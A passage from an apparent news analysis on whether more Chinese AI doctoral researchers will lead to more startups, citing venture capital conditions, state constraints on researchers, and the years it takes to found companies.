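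Findings from other countries would be a weaker guide. Where venture capital is plentiful, extra engineers may start companies, but in China they might take jobs at Alibaba or in a state laboratory. Chinese officials could change this by directing more public money to startups, but Wang of Eurasia Group told Osmonbekov that administrative processes and political mandates already leave university researchers too little room to choose their own work.

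Today's startup figures can't show whether more researchers bring more companies, because most of the students in Digital Science's count have not had time to found one. Yang started Moonshot about four years after finishing his doctorate. A doctoral student who graduates in 2027 and takes as long would start a company around 2031.
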